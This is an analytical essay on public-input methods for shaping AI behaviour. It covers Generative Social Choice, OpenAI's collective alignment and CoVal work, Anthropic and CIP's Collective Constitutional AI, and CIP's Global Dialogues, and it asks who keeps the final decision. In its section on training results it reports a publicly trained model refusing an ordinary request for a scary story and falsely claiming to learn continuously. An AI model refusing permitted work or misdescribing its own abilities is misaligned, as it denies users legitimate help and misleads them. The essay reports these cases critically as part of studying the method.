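OpenAI reports that in every Collective Dialogues session, a small group believed it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. A consensus policy does not represent their view. Generative Social Choice, whose team OpenAI also funded, instead reports several positions, each representing an equal share of the participants.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The software looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly by choosing the one whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It then sets aside the 20 people who like that statement most and repeats the search among the rest until it has five statements. GPT-4o predicts each person's rating of a statement and writes new statements for groups of like-minded people. Fish and colleagues found that it was bad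 at identifying those groups, so they used a clustering method for that step.

They prove that the result satisfies a stricter form of justified representation. If 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, such as "excellent", then at least one of them must have been matched to a statement they rate at least that high. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, which a method that picks from existing statements cannot offer. But the proof assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best wording. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

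To test the method, the team had 100 Americans write at length about abortion in August 2024 and produced five statements from their answers. A second sample of 100 people rated these and five statements that GPT-4o had written from the same answers with a single prompt. For each list, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that ratings were as high as possible. With the team's method, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", against 78 with the single prompt. That difference is small for a sample of 100, and most of the success seems to come from having five statements and a capable model. The researchers also looked for the largest group that a statement from the other list would have served better, in the sense of the guarantee. This group had five people for the team's list and nine for the single-prompt list, both well short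 of 20.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final check by the participants. People would vote on the model's statements and on one another's, and the convener would reject the model's list if the votes on a participant's statement showed that the list had ignored a large enough group. This would catch errors in the model's predictions, whatever their cause.

In the abortion test, three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. The list shows the division fairly, but an AI company that needs one rule still has to choose between the positions.

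### OpenAI compares the public with its Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes an attempt to revise the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, one from GPT-4o and three that a model had written to reflect different opinions. They explained their rankings, rated a set of criteria for a good answer, and could add their own.

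A reasoning model then ranked the same four answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. Participants never read the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement could have come from that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much did.

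OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the Model Spec ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher saw in one conversation that participants would want the AI to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher can read hundreds of thousands of rankings. The automated method can process that many, but its results depend on how one particular model interprets the Model Spec.

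OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI was less willing to change the rules with the most authority. It also gave weight to risks that participants could not see in a single answer, such as mass targeted political persuasion, and noted that people had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. These concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI could have put them to the participants, much as Konya and colleagues showed voters reasons for and against each policy.

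Participants never checked the final proposals either, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. Asking them would have been feasible, since in February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior.

The exercise doesn't fit Ovadya's definition of a collective response system, because participants ranked answers written by models rather than evaluating one another's. They could contribute criteria, but other participants didn't see them. OpenAI learned what a thousand people individually preferred, but not which participants' ideas the others would have supported, because they never voted on them.

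### CoVal

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published about 15,000 of the criteria, for 986 prompts, as a separate dataset in *CoVal*. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full version keeps contradictory criteria. A shorter "core" version uses language models and human review to merge the criteria into at most four compatible ones per prompt.

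Merging criteria can hide real disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version was to cover only those advantages, without moral or religious commentary. Others were to include Islamic context or the effects on gender equality. The core version includes gender equality but not religious context, so a reader would not know that people had disagreed about either. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

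The full version has a different weakness. To score an AI's answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. For a criterion with average rating $\bar r$ from $n$ people, the weight is

$$w=\bar r\,n^{1/4}$$

A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, has a weight of 10. One that 16 people rated 5 on average has the same weight, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so one enthusiastic author can count as much as 16 moderately favorable people. Showing new criteria to later participants, as All Our Ideas does with new ideas, would reveal whether anyone else agreed.

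In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the order of the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs. The scores evidently predict a group's average preference better than an individual's choice, so a company that trains a model to maximize them would be training it toward the average preference.

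OpenAI has continued to present this work as part of how it develops the Model Spec. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* named collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

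## Training a model on public principles, and who keeps the decision

OpenAI compared people's preferences with rules it had already written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, instead asked people for rules and trained a model on them. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

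The project used Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. Companies often tune a model by having people compare pairs of its answers, then rewarding it for the kind those people prefer. In Constitutional AI, as Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, another model makes the comparisons, guided by a written list of principles. Whoever writes the list therefore has a fairly direct influence on the finished model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* cites this influence as the method's appeal.

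### Recruiting the public

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. To qualify, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months.

This screen left out people who knew little about AI, although AI will affect them too. Huang and colleagues expected the screen to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't discuss it in any given month, so the screen probably excluded far more than the other 42%.

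The best defense of the screen is that pilots without it drew more spam, and attempts to explain the subject to participants did not solve the problem. The researchers recommend more teaching and more time for communities that have seen little of AI. Collective Dialogues included some teaching even in short online sessions.

### From 1,127 submissions to 75 principles

Participants voted in a modified version of Polis, which let them add a statement only after they had cast 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, because people in a pilot without seeds had been confused about what to write. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

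The researchers kept only 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which a 2023 chatbot could not do. Three of the remaining statements were about disability. One was that AI "should be accessible for people with disabilities", another was that it should also be adaptable and flexible, and the third was that it should be understanding.

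Next, the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share agreeing in each opinion group. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and worried that a much longer or shorter one might disrupt the training. The cutoff score was 0.723, which works out to about 85% agreement in each of the two groups Polis had found.

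The 275 statements received about 139 votes each on average, of which only around 50 would have come from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance could easily move a score by 0.05, so some statements near the cutoff were included or excluded by luck.

This process could still be criticized as majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers that criticism, because it let the smaller group block statements that the larger one liked. Huang and colleagues show groups of 708 and 386 people (a total of 1,094, somewhat more than the number of participants they report). But minorities that Polis didn't detect couldn't block statements in this way. If 14% of each group opposed a statement and the rest agreed, it would score 0.74 and pass despite the objections of about 140 people. Disabled participants probably belonged to both groups. If so, the method gave them no special protection, and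 the statements on disability passed because most other people liked them.

Selecting for agreement also favors statements that are hard to oppose. Under the final constitution, the model should prefer whichever response is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". The constitution doesn't settle whether individual liberty or the common good should come first, because two seed statements that took opposite sides both missed the cutoff. Huang and colleagues measured low polarization, with the median statement splitting people about as unevenly as a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. They see this as a sign of common ground. But people who agree that an AI should be fair may disagree about what is fair, and the researchers acknowledge that high-level principles can hide such differences.

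After the selection, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. The three statements on disability became principle 14 of 75, an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Merging matters because an idea that appears several times has more influence on training. In Anthropic's own constitution, the word "harmless" appears six times.

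The rewording also weakened some statements. Participants voted on whether the AI should never give information unless it was very confident. Under the training principle, the model chooses the response less likely to give information without that confidence, so if both responses are overconfident, it still chooses the milder one.

The researchers made choices at each of these steps that could have changed the result. They think the seeds probably made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least nine of the 21 seeds are in the final constitution, some merged with participants' statements, and five of the nine were inspired by Anthropic's own principles. Some of the later overlap between the two constitutions therefore came from the researchers. Participants did vote on the seeds, though, and didn't accept them all. Seeds on free speech,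 marginalized communities and support for democracy are missing from the final list.

The researchers fixed the moderation criteria in advance to limit their own influence. Two or three of them did the splitting and merging independently and then settled their differences. They published the anonymized votes and the code, so a skeptic can rebuild the constitution with a different cutoff, but only Anthropic could train Claude on the new version.

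### What the training changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Only Anthropic's included principles about not giving an impression of medical authority and about keeping responses unobjectionable if shared with children.

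| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from paid workers who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as "harmlessness" in the text. The second label is probably right, because the ratings are based on how often a model's responses won. If so, the model with Anthropic's constitution did better on this measure, not worse. Either way the difference is small, since a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons.

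The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain that drop, but it can't easily explain the other eight. The public constitution's repeated requests for impartiality may also have made the model readier to say it can't judge, which would improve its score on such questions whatever its principles on disability.

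A test that compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to political opinion surveys gives some support to this explanation. The public model matched them less well by two to three percentage points in every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often, which few people do in a survey. Participants asked for an impartial assistant, so they may have wanted a model that matches Americans' opinions slightly less well.

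Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the answers can't show how often the models differ. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model declined to take a view. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles favors the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was continuously learning and improving, while the other model correctly answered that it couldn't learn from new experiences. The public constitution contains a principle in favor of learning from mistakes, which probably seemed harmless to the people who voted for it. They had no examples of model behavior that might have shown them the problem.

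None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The paid raters were also a different group from the people who had voted on the statements. A simple way to check whether those voters got what they had asked for would have been to show them pairs of answers from the two models.

### What Anthropic adopted

*The Claude 3 Model Family*, which Anthropic published with the models' release in March 2024, states that the company added a principle on disability to Claude's constitution because of this work. So a request from a few survey participants reached a widely used AI system. But most of the constitution remained as Anthropic had published it in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas were new to the company, and this is the only one it reported adopting.

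Anthropic also credits the principle on disability with reducing stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment can't establish that, because it replaced the whole constitution at once. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without that principle.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains its reasons. Anthropic argues that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. This makes it harder to add a principle from the public, since a one-line Polis statement doesn't come with reasons. A future process would also have to collect reasons, as Collective Dialogues did before its final votes.

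Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback while writing the new constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues and external reviewers. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) complains that the document doesn't refer to the 2023 experiment or incorporate any of its lessons. The second complaint is harder to prove. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the constitution asks Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, which resembles the balance the 2023 participants wanted. But Anthropic could easily have arrived at this without their input.

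Anthropic has since consulted more widely, meeting in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution. One of them led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Anthropic reports markedly less misbehavior on several internal tests, though it doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause was responsible. Anthropic selected the participants for their expertise, so the conversations don't measure what the public wants.

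Anthropic has also interviewed 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team responsible says in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* that it uses its findings to inform changes to Claude's behavior. But people who don't use Claude had no part in this, and with interviews, the company's researchers decide which answers represent the group.

### Global Dialogues

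The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to collect public input regularly. Its *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes that run on Remesh, with participants from the online research panel Prolific. Some questions repeat in each round to track changes over time, and companies, governments and other partners can add their own.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The organization's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and over 10,000 people. Both also report a figure of 58%, but for different findings. In the first, 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. In the second, 58% think AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives.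 These could be answers to different questions in different rounds, but it is worth checking the published data before quoting the figure.

A company could act on some of the results. For example, about 73% of participants supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI. While 55% trusted AI chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that build them, which is a difficulty when those companies decide what to do with public input.

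CIP's claim that its participants are a representative sample of the globe is doubtful, because people without internet access can't join an online panel. Two-thirds of participants said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month, which suggests that the panel has a far higher share of regular AI users than the world's population.

It is hard to find a decision that the dialogues changed. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, and that governments on three continents drew on them in advisory reports and procurement planning. But it names no model, rule or purchase that would have been different without the findings, and its account of its own influence is not independent evidence.

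The more concrete results are tests of AI models. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes using the dialogues to check how well language models predict the answers of particular demographic groups. Through a separate platform called Weval, CIP also asked about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives what political bias in an AI looks like. The participants produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. CIP says that Weval's tests have influenced how companies tune and release models, again without naming a model. Outsiders can run such tests on a company's model whether or not the company has promised to listen, which is an advantage over a list of principles.

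### Who chooses the question and who can refuse the answer

Participation is token if people can speak but have no power over the decision. The public projects at AI companies are open to this criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic have both served as a "committed audience" for CIP's assemblies. A company in this role promises to take the public's views into account, but it can keep that promise by reading the results and changing nothing.

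A company may have good reasons to refuse a public proposal. The model trained on the public constitution wouldn't tell scary stories and gave a false account of its own learning, and the democratic process alone wouldn't be a good reason for Anthropic to release it. The principle on disability also shows that consultation without binding power can have some effect. These arguments justify refusing particular proposals, but they don't explain why the company should be able to refuse without giving reasons. Anthropic could publish a short answer to each public principle it leaves out, so that participants know whether it considered their idea unsafe, unworkable or unimportant.

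The company also chooses the question. In 2023 Anthropic and CIP asked participants what rules a chatbot should follow, but not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or whom it should sell them to. Huang and colleagues recognize that their method doesn't cover such decisions and that their work could distract from them.

The 2026 constitution, for example, covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones, and Abiri reports that the company told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, these limits came from the company's contract, not the constitution. Having the public write the entire constitution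 would therefore not have changed the dispute.

Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, justifies the company's role differently. Speaking for himself in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he argues that publishing such a document lets people see which behavior a company intends, object to it, and choose another AI. This is a real benefit, and it extends to people whom no sample would include. Abiri replies that openness is not democratic authorization, since readers of the constitution still cannot make Anthropic change it. He is right, although customers who leave can put some pressure on the company.

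Abiri's use of the 2023 experiment is less convincing. He takes it as proof that public input leads to different and in some respects better results, but the evidence for "better" comes largely from BBQ. He also objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. But a thousand Americans, all already familiar with AI, could not have authorized those values for the world either. Huang and colleagues are careful not to claim that their participants spoke even for the United States.

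Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority but does not specify their form. He proposes that the public take part directly in drafting the constitutions that companies use for training. Polis and Remesh would work equally well for a public institution. In Taiwan's consultation, the government wrote the regulations, and Uber was only one of the parties that had to respond.
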